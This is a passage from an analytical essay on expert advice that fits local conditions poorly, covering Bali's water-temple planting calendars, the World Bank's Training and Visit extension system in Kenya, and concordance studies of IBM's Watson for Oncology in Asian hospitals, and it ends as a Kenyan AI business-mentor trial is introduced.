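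In practice, however, cooperation takes more than agreeing on a planting date. The game treats each subak as a single player, but individual members could cheat. Subaks fine people for stealing water, and Brooks and colleagues describe harsher penalties, including cutting off a member's supply. Coordination can also fail. Lansing, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Averting Evolutionary Suicide from the Tragedy of the Commons*, surveyed 496 farmers in 20 subaks and found that 16 of the subaks were similarly cooperative and four were less so. One of the four, Mantring, had poorly synchronised irrigation, frequent water theft and the lowest harvest of the 20.

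### The simulation

Two farmers can plant on the same date, but if a whole valley did, it might run out of water. To find out how much coordination works best, Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer built a computer simulation of 172 subaks along the Oos and Petanu rivers. According to *The Blind Spot in the Green Revolution*, a teaching case by Wei, Burnside and Che-Castaldo, the program calculated rainfall, river flow, irrigation demand, rice growth and the spread of pests for each subak in each month. When Lansing and Kremer entered the real rainfall and planting schedules for two harvests in 1989, the correlation between predicted and actual yields was about 0.90.

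They then changed only the calendar. According to the Boston Globe, they tested seven arrangements, from one schedule for the whole watershed to a separate schedule for each subak. Ludwig and Poliseli (2018) summarise the results in *Relating traditional and academic ecological knowledge*. A single schedule put the most strain on the water supply, and 172 separate ones produced the most pest damage. The temples' actual arrangement, which grouped the subaks into 14 schedules, kept both problems low. It also gave the highest yields, and according to the Boston Globe this was true of both new and old varieties.

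In another set of runs, Lansing and Kremer gave the subaks random calendars and let each one copy the most successful of its four nearest neighbours at the end of each year. Within ten simulated years the subaks had settled into clusters that matched the real pattern under the temples. Lansing and Miller's own experiments with the program show that the result depends on pest damage. At present-day levels of damage, large blocks of fields synchronised their planting, but when damage was set low, only a few adjacent subaks did. Lansing's claim, quoted by the Santa Fe Institute, that it is almost impossible for such a network not to emerge is therefore too strong.

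The comparison of calendars is good evidence that timing matters, because nothing else differed between the runs. How well the program predicts losses from continuous cropping is less certain, because Lansing and Kremer checked it against harvests from several years after the crisis. The copying experiment shows only that neighbours could have arrived at the temples' pattern without a central plan, not whether they did.

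### What the Asian Development Bank concluded

By the mid-1980s many farmers wanted the temples to set the irrigation schedule again. Lansing writes that the Bank's consultants attributed this to religious conservatism and recommended pesticides. He had little success persuading Bank officials until he could show them the simulation.

The Boston Globe reported in 1994 that the Bank had "admitted its error". *SBE Nuggets*, a summary by the National Science Foundation, which funded Lansing's research, also says that officials acknowledged the serious harm their policy had done. The passage Lansing quotes from the Bank's own 1988 evaluation is more limited. The evaluators had interviewed temple leaders at Batur and credited them with a key part in properly establishing some 45 new subaks over ten years, often with technical advice. They contrasted this with the "minimal success" of the Bank's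 project office in developing new irrigation areas and suggested that the office consult the temple leaders. The passage concedes that the temple leaders knew more about organising irrigation than the project office did, but it does not mention pests or blame continuous planting for the failed harvests.

The Indonesian government went further. By 2004, according to Lansing and Miller, it recognised and supported the temples' role in pest control.

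### How much of the damage came from the calendar

Lansing and Miller call the episode a natural experiment, but it doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the planting dates. The programme changed the seed, the chemicals and the dates together, and there was no comparable area where only the dates changed. The new varieties' weakness against pests must account for some of the losses, and pesticides probably added to the losses by killing the insects that eat pests.

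The anthropologist Andrew Vayda accused Lansing of ruling out such alternatives from the start. Hauser-Schäublin's *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper* (2012) reports his argument that the two main insect pests after the 1960s, the brown planthopper and the green leafhopper, had been much less of a threat before then. This could mean that the old calendars did little to control these pests, or that the calendars had kept them rare.

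Results from neighbouring Java suggest that the size of the area matters. Synchronised planting controlled pests well in areas of 10 to 100 hectares with short fallows, but rather poorly across thousands of hectares with long fallows, apparently because the pests' natural enemies recovered too slowly. A single calendar for all of Bali might therefore have failed even with unlimited water.

Together with the simulation and the measured difference in pest losses, this is good evidence that coordinated planting mattered in Bali. It is unknown how much of the fall in output came from abandoning it.

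### Who set the calendars, and why

Lansing describes irrigation as run by farmers through their subaks and temples, without kings or officials in charge. Historians of Bali dispute this. *Dams and Dynasty, and the Colonial Transformation of Balinese Irrigation Management* (Schulte Nordholt, 2010) draws on archives and long fieldwork in the former kingdom of Mengwi and concludes that large-scale irrigation before Dutch rule depended largely on royal dynasties. Hauser-Schäublin has argued that rival lords competed for supremacy within the Batur temple, and she rejects the assumption that subaks kept the same form for 900 years.

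She also accuses Lansing of choosing evidence to fit his theory. She writes that in the 2012 exchange, Lansing and a co-author dismissed traditional chronicles as unreliable history when she relied on them, yet used a poem as a historical source to argue that lords had no part in building dams. Brooks and colleagues leave the question open because both the written and archaeological records have gaps.

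This dispute has little bearing on the agronomy, since leaving neighbouring fields fallow at the same time starves pests whether a king or a farmers' meeting orders it. It matters more to an adviser who needs to know whom to consult and whether the farmers could rebuild the system by themselves.

Vayda and another critic, Daniel Falvo, also question whether the temples were ever meant to control pests. There is some evidence that they were. Lansing and Miller point out that traditional Balinese manuscripts mention rice pests, and according to Lansing, priests and farmers argued in the 1980s that the temples were needed both to share water and to reduce pests through common fallows. Ludwig and Poliseli take the case as proof that the farmers understood how the fallows worked. But those farmers had just lived through the outbreaks, which may have taught them what the fallows did, so their arguments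 are weaker evidence of what earlier generations intended.

### What a question about goals would have missed

If Vayda and Falvo are right, the calendars controlled pests as a by-product of practices that farmers followed for other reasons, such as sharing water or honouring the goddess, so farmers asked about their goals would not have mentioned pests. If Lansing is right, the farmers knew that the fallows controlled pests, but they might still not have mentioned it. If asked what they wanted from their fields, they could have answered "a bigger harvest", which the programme offered.

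In the 1998 survey, most farmers in the middle and lower parts of a subak named water as a worse problem than pests, perhaps because coordinated planting was already keeping pests down. An adviser who acted on their answers alone might have recommended staggered planting, which eases the water shortage but allows pests to return. A trial of the new rice on a few fields could have been just as misleading if fallows in the surrounding fields were still keeping pest numbers low.

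Questions about the practice itself would have been more likely to work, such as why neighbouring fields lie empty at the same time and what would happen if they did not. One could also infer people's goals from what they already do, but might mistake a useful side effect for an aim. By the 1980s officials hardly needed to ask, because farmers and priests were telling them. Wei and colleagues write that planners dismissed these warnings because they saw the temples as purely religious. Lansing finds the same mistake in the colonial archives, where Dutch officials recorded some of the temples' practical work but then classed the temples as religious institutions.

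The farmers who wanted the temple calendars back were not asking to give up the new rice, which earned them cash. The package had tied the seed to continuous planting, but farmers could use the seed without planting continuously. In the 1990s Lansing worked with Indonesian agricultural officials on a version of the simulation that extension agents and farmers could use to fit fast-growing varieties into the temples' schedules.

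## Training and Visit extension: one schedule of messages for dozens of countries

Officials in Bali heard from farmers and priests that harvests were failing, but did not act. An extension service that visits villages on a fixed schedule should do better, because its officers can report farmers' problems as well as deliver advice. This was part of the idea behind Training and Visit, the system that carried recommendations such as Kenya's maize package to villages. The World Bank began promoting it in 1975. Sources differ on how far it spread. Anderson and Feder report more than 70 countries by 1995, but *The rise and fall of training and visit extension* (Anderson, Feder and Ganguly, 2006) gives over 50 developing countries by 1998.

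### The fortnightly cycle

Extension officers often had other public duties, such as collecting statistics and handling loan paperwork. Training and Visit removed most of these duties so that officers could concentrate on technical advice. It also put officers under a single line of command, provided specialists to train them, and offered better pay and transport.

Gautam (2000) describes the plan for Kenya in *Agricultural Extension: The Kenya Experience*, a World Bank evaluation. Each field officer divided 400 to 800 farm families into eight groups, and visited four groups one week and the other four the next. The officer could not see a whole group in one day, so he or she worked mainly with five to ten contact farmers in each, about a tenth of the families. Every two weeks the officers spent a full day learning the messages for the coming fortnight. They then demonstrated the practices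 in those messages to the contact farmers and relied on them to tell their neighbours. The specialists who trained the officers attended monthly workshops with researchers.

The plan assumed, without saying so, that researchers would produce enough new advice to fill a fortnightly schedule and that what worked for the contact farmers would work for their neighbours. Officers were to start with simple, cheap improvements. According to Gautam, the plan implicitly assumed that these would earn farmers enough to pay for costlier methods later.

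Kenya tried the system in two districts in 1982 and then extended it to 30 of its 41 districts over three years. The most valuable new technology, hybrid maize, had already spread widely, with half of Kenya's smallholders growing it by 1977. Recommendations for most farming practices hardly changed over the next 15 years. When training sessions became less frequent, most of the specialists explained that there was "nothing new to say".

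### Why mismatch went unseen

Gautam found that managers counted visits and checked whether officers had followed their assigned routes, but did not monitor the quality of the meetings. Despite these checks, visits fell far short of the plan. In a 1997 survey of almost 600 households, only 7 per cent of contact farmers and 2 per cent of all farmers met an officer at least once a month in their own or a neighbour's field.

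A suspension of project funds disrupted the service for almost all of 1996. Sixty per cent of contact farmers and 88 per cent of other farmers noticed no change. Kenya's agriculture ministry objected that a year was too short for farmers to notice much and that the government might have found money elsewhere. The evaluators replied that no official had mentioned replacement funds. A farmer used to a visit every fortnight would surely have noticed a year without visits.

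The contact farmers were a poor guide to other farmers' needs. They tended to be better educated, and a field officer in one district reported that staff had handpicked most of them. Only 31 per cent of other farmers knew of a contact farmer nearby, and only 22 per cent of those regularly received advice from one.

Little of what officers learned reached the people who developed the advice. Anderson and Feder write that the regular meetings with researchers gave extension services little influence over research priorities. In Kenya the link broke down completely after the national research institute separated from the ministry, and the two did not agree to restore it until 1993. So little information came back through the extension service that several regional research centres went to farmers directly to ask about their problems.

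Farmers had no say in choosing the messages and no way to hold an officer to account for bad ones. Asking farmers whether they were satisfied would not have revealed the problem. Among those who received advice at least once a year, 86 per cent rated it useful and applicable, but only about 40 per cent had applied it. Gautam interprets this to mean that they thought the advice was probably good, but not meant for them. They may also have been reluctant to criticise it.

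Visitors from abroad saw even less. Gautam describes delegations that arrived in three to five vehicles and almost always met successful farmers, most of whom kept a diary for visiting dignitaries to sign. In one district funded by both the World Bank and another donor, representatives of both came on the same visit, and local officials quietly asked colleagues which programme they should praise. When the officials learned that the Bank's representative was an evaluator and that they could speak freely, they made clear that they preferred the other donor's programme.

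### What farmers wanted instead

In the 1997 survey, twice as many farmers needed advice on complex practices (such as choosing fertiliser doses and controlling pests) as on simple ones (such as planting times and spacing). But when farmers named the advice they found most applicable, they named simple practices twice as often as complex ones, which Gautam takes as a measure of what the service supplied. The World Bank's Operations Evaluation Department (1999), in a summary of the Kenyan study, adds that poorer farmers wanted cheaper methods, help with marketing and advice on crops that wealthier farmers did not grow. Farmers also wanted fewer visits, with a median request of three a year compared with the 26 planned.

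The fixed schedule also displaced useful work that did not fit it. Kenya had run a soil conservation programme since 1974. Conserving soil takes cooperation between neighbours, and an officer cannot demonstrate it on a small plot or reduce it to a simple message. The programme ended when Training and Visit arrived, and returned in 1988 as a separate branch with Swedish support.

The advice seems to have had the wrong objective as well as the wrong topics. Gautam compared farms with the most efficient ones in their district. On average, a farm that matched their technique could have produced the same harvest with 69 per cent of its inputs. If it had also bought the most economical mix of inputs at local prices, it could have done so at 30 per cent of its actual cost. These figures are rough because the method is sensitive to errors in the data, but they suggest that farmers had more to gain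 from help with choosing what to buy than from more of the lessons in growing technique that the service mostly offered.

Gautam nevertheless concludes that the main obstacle to adopting the recommended practices was a lack of information. Even for the more complex recommendations, over 80 per cent of the farmers who knew about them had adopted them at some point. But hardly any farmers were still following the most complex ones in 1997, so many must have tried them and stopped. Farmers most often said they had not adopted a practice, or had given it up, because they lacked money. Very few blamed low returns, although a farmer who bought fertiliser and did not earn back the cost might well describe the problem as a lack of money. Given the losses in the Busia trials, farmers who knew more about the official recommendations would not necessarily have been better off.

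### Did it raise harvests?

Evaluations of the system reached different conclusions. Anderson and Feder report that Feder and Slade found higher yields in the Indian state of Haryana three years after the system began. Hussain, Byerlee and Heisey (1994) found no significant effect in Pakistan after a longer period. Both results could be right, because extension usually helps most when a technology is new and few farmers know about it. The same schedule of visits could be worthwhile at first and achieve little once most farmers had learned about the technology.

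In Kenya, two teams reached opposite conclusions from the same data. Bindlish and Evenson (1993) used a 1990 household survey and estimated very high returns to extension. Their result helped justify the system's rapid expansion in Africa. By the end of 1997, 22 African countries had national programmes, and active World Bank projects there were worth more than 700 million dollars.

In *Reconsidering the Evidence on Returns to T&V Extension in Kenya*, Gautam and Anderson (1999) reanalyzed the survey after correcting several errors in measurement and data processing, and found the high returns less robust. When they also allowed for lasting differences between regions, they could no longer establish any positive return.

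Regions matter because Kenya had posted more officers to its more productive areas. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a fertile valley has four officers and yields 20 sacks a plot, while a dry hillside has two officers and yields 10. Even if the officers achieve nothing, a comparison of the two places will credit each additional officer with 5 sacks. In symbols:

yield = a + b × officers + chance

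Here a is the lasting advantages of a place, such as its soil and rainfall, and b is the true effect of an officer. If officers are concentrated where a is high, an estimate of b from a single year's survey will include part of a. Allowing for regional differences removes some of this error, but Gautam and Anderson could not establish from one year's data what caused those differences.

For the later evaluation, Gautam therefore followed farms over time. Interviewers in 1997 returned to households that had also been in a 1982 survey, and in many cases in the 1990 one. Subtracting a farm's earlier result from its later one cancels a, as long as the advantages of the place have not changed:

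change in yield = b × change in officers + chance

This creates a new problem if poorer areas are catching up. Suppose the valley gets two more officers and still yields 20 sacks, while the hillside keeps its two and rises to 14. Each additional officer now appears to reduce the harvest by 2 sacks. Gautam found this pattern in the Kenyan data, where more extension went with smaller gains in productivity. The remedy was to add each area's starting yield to the calculation:

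change in yield = b × change in officers + c × starting yield + chance

In effect, this compares places that began at a similar level. The estimate of c was negative, confirming that poorer areas were catching up, and b was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The reanalysis does not prove that extension had no effect, because each comparison covered only about 200 to 300 farms and harvests vary a great deal for other reasons. Kenya had also introduced the system across most of its farmland so quickly that no good comparison area remained. Gautam thinks the first project probably brought some early benefits that did not last. But the reanalysis does show that the high returns reported in 1993 were not reliable evidence for expanding the system.

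### Cost and collapse

The reviews attribute the system's end mainly to money, not to its uniform messages. According to Anderson and colleagues, it disappeared chiefly because domestic budgets could not cover its high running costs. Anderson and Feder report that it cost 25 to 40 per cent more than the systems it replaced, largely because it needed more staff. When World Bank funding ended, country after country returned to its earlier, lower level of spending.

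Kenya's costs rose even more steeply. The number of agricultural field officers doubled between 1982 and 1996, from 3,328 to 6,841. Annual spending per farm household, adjusted for inflation, rose from about 4 dollars to 13, although the earlier figure covers only some districts. Salaries took about 80 per cent of the operating budget, which left too little for transport. Many officers went back to speaking at public meetings, the method that Training and Visit was meant to replace. This was probably the better use of their time for simple messages.

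Poorly matched advice may still have made the system harder to save. Gautam asked farmers what they would pay to keep receiving visits. More than 90 per cent of those who wanted advice were willing to pay something, but the average offer was 346 shillings a year, against public spending of about 876 per farm. Half offered 160 shillings or less. The question was hypothetical, and farmers might have offered more for advice that suited them better. However, a tailored service with equally frequent visits would have cost at least as much, and Gautam had no tailored service on a similar scale to compare with the uniform one.

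### Giving farmers more control

One way to make advisers responsive is to let farmers hire them. Anderson and Feder describe schemes in which small groups of farmers contract for the advice they want, often with a public subsidy. An adviser who wastes their time can lose the contract. But poorer farmers tend to buy less advice, partly because it is hard to judge the value of information before having it. Some governments have instead moved extension to local authorities, which are closer to the farmers they serve. In Colombia this significantly increased staff and costs, and local politicians may be tempted to use extension officers for other work, such as election campaigns.

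Farmer field schools began in Asia to teach rice growers integrated pest management, in which farmers observe a crop and its insects before deciding whether to spray. A group of 20 to 25 farmers meets for 9 to 12 half-days over one growing season and runs its own experiments. Some members then train as teachers for other groups. The aim is for farmers to base decisions on what they see in their own fields, so the method should in principle suit varied farms better than a fixed message.

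The early evaluations were disappointing. In Indonesia, Feder, Murgai and Quizon (2004) found no significant effect on yields or pesticide use, either among trained farmers or in their communities. Unchanged yields would not have meant failure if farmers had used less pesticide. Anderson and Feder conclude that both the curriculum and the teaching approach needed rethinking. Farmers took an active part in the lessons, but the organisers had set the curriculum in advance, and supervisors checked that trainers followed it and the timetable.

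Field schools also cost a lot per farmer trained, so reaching large numbers depended on graduates teaching others. Few graduates in Indonesia or the Philippines did so on any scale. Rola, Jamias and Quizon (2002) found that little of what Philippine farmers learned reached their neighbours, probably because it was hard to explain in casual conversation. The skill of judging what one's own field needs was harder to pass on than the simple messages that had spread easily among farmers in Kenya.

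## Watson for Oncology: one New York hospital's judgement in Asian clinics

Training and Visit needed thousands of officers to carry one set of recommendations to farms, and IBM tried to do something similar for cancer treatment with software. Its Watson for Oncology drew heavily on the judgement of doctors at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and recommended treatments for individual patients in other countries. IBM released it in 2015, and more than 200 institutions had adopted it by the time Draulis, Rhee and colleagues (2020) reviewed its first four years in *A systematic review of concordance studies using Watson for Oncology*. Hospitals in India, South Korea, China and Thailand compared its recommendations with the treatments their own doctors had chosen. The two agreed for 12 to 96 per cent of patients, depending on the hospital and the cancer.

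### How the system learned and ranked

Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021) report in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* that Watson's training took more than four years. Its sources included the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. *Concordance assessment of Watson for Oncology in breast cancer chemotherapy* also lists more than 300 journals and textbooks, Sloan Kettering's own treatment guideline, and literature its experts had picked by hand. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) explain in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* that the system also contained training cases that served as its "ground truth". For breast cancer, experts approved 270 patient attributes that could affect the choice of treatment, such as other illnesses,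 tumour characteristics and earlier therapy.

A doctor or nurse typed in the patient's details, and within a minute Watson sorted the possible treatments by colour. Green treatments were recommended and had strong evidence, amber ones were suitable alternatives, and red ones were not recommended. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* reports that Sloan Kettering's oncologists checked updates every one to two months.

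Watson linked its recommendations to published studies, but a doctor in Seoul or Bangkok could not easily tell how much of a green label came from the evidence and how much from the way New York doctors applied it. The label also rested on an unstated assumption that the patient could obtain, afford and tolerate the same treatments as a patient at Sloan Kettering.

### Ninety-three per cent in Bengaluru

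Hospitals tested Watson against their tumour boards, which are meetings where surgeons, oncologists, pathologists and other specialists choose a treatment together. The usual measure was simple:

agreement rate = patients whose local treatment Watson marked green or amber / all patients compared

Some researchers counted green only, which gives a much lower figure.

The best-known result came from Manipal Hospital in Bengaluru, India. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) reported 93 per cent agreement across 638 breast cancer cases. Several of the researchers worked for IBM, which promoted such comparisons in *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson* and likened the system to a second opinion.

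The figure comes from a second round, in which the board reconsidered the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, because some of its decisions dated from 2014 and Watson's recommendations were from 2016. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, points out that the board did not reconsider the other cases, although it might have changed its mind about some of them too. The agreement rate could therefore only rise or stay the same. In the first round it was 73 per cent, and the board chose one of Watson's green treatments in only 46 per cent of cases. Coiera also notes that the length of the amber list is unknown, and a long enough list would include almost any reasonable choice.

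Early publicity mixed different definitions of agreement. The ASCO Post's *IBM Watson for Oncology Platform Shows High Degree of Concordance* reported 90 per cent agreement overall, but nearly 80 per cent for cancers that had not spread and 45 per cent for those that had. An overall rate cannot be higher than the rates for both of its parts, so these figures cannot all use the same definition.

### The wider record

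Zhou, Zeng and Li pooled nine studies of 2,463 patients from India, South Korea and China. Local doctors had chosen a treatment that Watson had marked green for 53 per cent of them. They had chosen either a green or an amber treatment for about 82 per cent of the 1,807 patients for whom this was known. The table covers four cancers for which both rates are based on the same patients. The overall rates are calculated from the numbers of patients at each stage.

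| Cancer | Patients | Green or amber, stages I–III | Green or amber, stage IV | Green or amber, all stages | Green only, all stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 890 | 91% | 82% | 89% | 61% |
| Rectal | 148 | 94% | 79% | 90% | 82% |
| Lung | 374 | 63% | 91% | 80% | 36% |
| Stomach | 107 | 69% | 42% | 58% | 30% |

Agreement was usually lower for stage IV cancers, which have spread to distant parts of the body and often have no standard treatment. In lung cancer, however, agreement was higher at stage IV. Across all cancers, the difference between stages was small enough to be due to chance.

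Agreement also varied widely between studies of the same cancer. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026) list 26 studies of Watson in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*. For stomach cancer, agreement ranged from 12 per cent among 42 patients in one Chinese study to 88 per cent among 65 patients in Incheon, South Korea.

Part of the spread in agreement rates comes from which patients each hospital included. In Daegu, South Korea, Park and Chae found 87 per cent agreement between Watson and the tumour board among 322 stomach cancer patients (*The Fidelity of Artificial Intelligence to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations for Patients*, 2023). Half of these patients were in stage I, and for nearly all of them the board recommended only monitoring after surgery. In Qingdao, China, agreement was 54.5 per cent among 235 patients,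 most of them in stage III or IV. If Daegu had had Qingdao's mix of stages but kept its own rate of agreement at each stage, its overall rate would have been about 76 per cent. In stage IV the two hospitals' rates were almost identical, at 46 and 48 per cent. A hospital that read only the overall figures could easily have concluded that Watson suited Korea but not China.

### Drugs, prices and patients

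Many disagreements arose because the drug Watson recommended was not available locally. Zhao and colleagues, as summarised by Wu and colleagues, found that Watson's recommendations matched the board's for 27.5 per cent of 102 Chinese patients with metastatic breast cancer. Two-fifths of the disagreements were over CDK4/6 inhibitors, drugs that slow the division of cancer cells, which China had not yet approved. A slightly larger share arose because Watson recommended a single chemotherapy drug where the board preferred a combination.

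Chinese lung cancer doctors often prescribed icotinib and Endostar, two medicines developed in China that were missing from Watson's lists. Liu and colleagues (2018) calculated that adding them would have raised agreement between Watson and the doctors from 65.8 to 93.2 per cent among their 149 patients.

Cost could rule out a drug even when it was available. According to Zhou and colleagues, Watson recommended trastuzumab for a common type of breast cancer, but its price often forced Chinese patients to start with chemotherapy. In one Korean hospital, both Watson and the tumour board recommended regorafenib for advanced rectal cancer, yet some patients received an older drug because national insurance did not cover regorafenib. An agreement rate that compares Watson's recommendations with the doctors' would count these cases as successes, although the patients could not follow the advice.

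A change in local policy could also make Watson's advice differ more from local practice. Lee and colleagues (2018) studied 656 Korean colon cancer patients, some treated before national insurance began to pay for biologic drugs and some after. Watson kept ranking older chemotherapy first, and its agreement with Korean doctors on metastatic disease fell from 64.2 to 20.3 per cent as they switched to the newly affordable drugs.

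In a study of 1,977 Chinese breast cancer patients, a third of the reasons doctors gave for departing from Watson's advice were that it did not follow the American national guidelines, so not every disagreement was between American and Asian practice. Only 11 per cent of the reasons were that the treatment was unavailable in China. Nearly half were the doctors' own clinical judgement, a category that could cover almost any reason.

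Doctors also knew things about their patients that Watson did not take into account. Zhou and colleagues describe a patient with both lung cancer and active tuberculosis. The standard chemotherapy and radiotherapy might have let the infection spread fatally, so the doctors treated the tuberculosis first. In another case, Watson ruled out a drug combination because of one poor kidney test result. The doctors suspected a temporary problem, repeated the test a week later and went ahead with the drugs.

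### Stomach cancer in Qingdao

In *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020) list what the Qingdao doctors did in each of the 107 cases where they disagreed with Watson:

| Local treatment | Watson's position | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| S-1 plus oxaliplatin (chemotherapy) | Not on its lists | 55 |
| Other chemotherapy | Did not recommend it | 19 |
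| Surgery after drug treatment in stage IV | Continue drugs, or give radiotherapy | 11 |
| Chemotherapy alone | Add radiotherapy | 11 |
| Drugs including apatinib, developed in China | Not on its lists | 6 |
| Removal through an endoscope | Conventional surgery | 3 |
| Heated chemotherapy in the abdomen | Not on its lists | 2 |

The largest group of disagreements, 55 cases, involved S-1, a capsule drug that is routine in East Asia. Watson offered a similar combination with capecitabine instead. Tian and colleagues cite research in which the two combinations were similarly safe and effective. If that is right, a patient who could get either lost little by following Watson, and these disagreements are almost no evidence of the quality of its advice. If Watson had listed the S-1 combination, agreement would have risen from 54.5 to 77.9 per cent.

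Park and Chae explain that American guidelines still classed S-1 as investigational in 2018, so Sloan Kettering did not use it. Because Watson was trained on the hospital's practice, it left the drug off its list, even for patients in countries where any oncologist could prescribe it.

The disagreement over surgery for stage IV cancer was more a question of evidence. The Qingdao doctors operated on some patients whose cancer had shrunk or disappeared on drugs, and believed this improved their chances. Watson recommended continuing drug treatment until the disease progressed. One of these policies may well keep patients alive longer, and a trial could show which.

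The evidence for a treatment can also depend on a hospital's other practices, so advice about care after surgery assumes a particular kind of operation. In Daegu, Watson recommended chemotherapy after surgery for five stage I patients, but the board chose monitoring. Surgeons there had removed more lymph nodes than is usual in Western countries, and the board judged that chemotherapy would add little benefit relative to its side effects.

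The disagreement over radiotherapy was partly about supply and partly about values. Tian and colleagues attribute the Chinese preference for chemotherapy alone to limited equipment and expertise, but also to radiotherapy's extra side effects and expense. Better equipment and more expertise would remove the first obstacle, but the patient should still decide whether a possible gain in survival justifies the side effects and expense.

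The influence of values on treatment choices is clearest for the oldest patients. For four people in Daegu with stage III cancer, all over 80 and in poor general health, Watson recommended drugs that would have required frequent hospital stays. The board chose S-1 alone, partly to spare them the inconvenience. A patient who wanted to live as long as possible might have chosen differently. Age had a similar effect in Bengaluru, where agreement with Watson fell sharply for patients over 65. Coiera suggests that Watson may not have accounted for older patients' other illnesses and preferences.

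The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argues in *Computer knows best?* (2019) that fixed and hidden value judgements in such systems threaten shared decisions between doctor and patient. Di Nucci replies in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* that her argument confuses evidence-based advice with decision-making. The distinction holds as long as the doctor discusses the choice with the patient. But the ranking already reflects a judgement about how to weigh survival against side effects and time in hospital, and a patient who sees only the green option may not realise there is a choice to discuss.

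In practice these causes are hard to separate. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology among Patients*, sorted 38 disagreements in Incheon by cause, counting only green treatments as agreement. They attributed three to cost. Their table lists another 11 as differences over chemotherapy for metastatic cancer, but they explain in the text that Korean insurance did not cover the treatments Watson recommended. Insurance may therefore account for between three and 14 of the 38.

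### Testing agreement as a measure

Agreement between Watson and the doctors does not show that either was right. Andrew Norden of IBM acknowledged to Fierce Biotech (*IBM Watson agrees with cancer docs on treatment options*) that the Indian study was not designed to show whether the machine or the doctors were right. He also said, however, that the study's high agreement rate validated the system as useful.

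Suwanvecho and colleagues tried to find out who was right when the two disagreed. At Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, they paired Watson's green treatments with those that patients had actually received, for breast, lung, colon and rectal cancer. In 166 of the 313 pairs the treatments were identical. A panel of experienced oncologists judged the other 147 without knowing which treatment came from Watson:

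| Panel's verdict | Pairs | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both acceptable | 53 | 36% |
| Only Watson's unacceptable | 47 | 32% |
| Only the hospital's unacceptable | 19 | 13% |
| Both unacceptable | 28 | 19% |

More than a third of the disagreements were therefore harmless, and in nearly another third the hospital's own treatment was unacceptable. Watson still did worse overall, with 75 unacceptable treatments compared with the hospital's 47. The panel considered the chemotherapy Watson recommended for one lung cancer patient too toxic for someone aged 75. For one patient with rectal cancer, the panel found both treatments out of date.

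This was a much better test than an agreement rate, but "acceptable" still meant consistent with the hospital's own practice, so the panel might have rejected a better treatment that the hospital did not use. The panel also did not review cases where Watson and the hospital chose the same treatment, so it would have missed any mistake they shared. Suwanvecho and colleagues, whose work IBM funded, left out cases in which Watson's treatment was unavailable in Thailand, which removed one of the main sources of mismatch elsewhere.

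The evidence on survival is weaker than it looks. In Qingdao, patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the rest. Adjusted for the stage and type of cancer, their risk of dying at any given time was still about 63 per cent lower. Two Chinese studies of colorectal cancer also found longer survival when the doctors' choices matched Watson's advice.

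Doctors are most likely to depart from standard treatment when a patient is unusually ill, which would produce the same pattern even if Watson's advice made no difference. In Qingdao, over half of the patients in the disagreement group received the S-1 combination, which Tian and colleagues consider as good as Watson's alternative. So that choice of drug can hardly explain such a large gap in survival.

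A proper test would have compared patients whose doctors consulted Watson with similar patients whose doctors did not, as researchers later did with an AI clinical assistant in Nairobi. None of the nine studies in Zhou and colleagues' meta-analysis used random assignment. In 2023, Park and Chae were still calling for a large study of whether Watson's recommendations improved survival.

There is some evidence that Watson changed what doctors chose. Wu and colleagues report an American study of 88 breast cancer cases in which breast cancer specialists agreed with Watson 81 per cent of the time, whether or not they had seen its advice. Among doctors new to breast cancer, agreement rose from 62.5 to 88 per cent once they saw it. IBM's partners in Bengaluru had suggested Watson would be most helpful where specialists were scarce, but doctors in such places would also be the least likely to notice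 when its advice did not suit their patients.

### Local systems and language models

In 2022, IBM sold the data and analytics business of Watson Health, the division behind the system, to the investment firm Francisco Partners. By then Chinese developers had built advisory systems based on Chinese guidelines. Wu and colleagues report that the advice of one such system for stomach cancer matched the tumour board's for 93 per cent of 213 patients. Its advice was far closer to local practice than Watson's had been in Qingdao, although a system built from local guidelines will naturally match the decisions of doctors who follow them.

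It is not yet clear whether language models repeat Watson's pattern. Wu and colleagues found 15 studies up to February 2025 that compared language models with tumour boards. Ten were German, and none came from India, China or Thailand. More than half had 20 patients or fewer, and the models, such as ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now several generations old. Agreement with the boards ranged from 16 per cent for ten breast cancer patients to 93 per cent for 171 men with prostate cancer. Even for ChatGPT-3.5 alone, it ranged from 35 to 83 per cent across three German studies of 20 breast cancer cases each.

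The wording of the request explains some of this variation. In a Spanish study of lung cancer, including clinical guidelines in the request improved agreement. A doctor can also tell a language model which drugs the hospital stocks, what the insurer covers and how the patient feels about long hospital stays. This is an advantage over Watson, whose users had to wait for IBM to add a missing drug. If the doctor leaves out these details, the model relies on its defaults.

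## An AI business mentor in Kenya that helped some owners and hurt others

Doctors who used Watson could reject a treatment that did not suit their patient, but a shopkeeper who asks a chatbot for business advice usually has to judge the answer alone. In 2023, researchers from American business schools gave an AI mentor to half of 640 small business owners in Kenya. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports no clear effect on revenue and profit overall. But owners who had been earning less than most did worse with the mentor than without it, and those who had been earning more may have gained.

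### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited owners across Kenya through a Facebook advertisement that did not mention AI. They kept only those who passed basic attention checks and completed three surveys before the trial. Most of these owners farmed or sold food or clothes, and more than a third already used ChatGPT every week. Their average age was 26, two-thirds were men and just over half had finished college, so the results may not hold for older or less educated owners.

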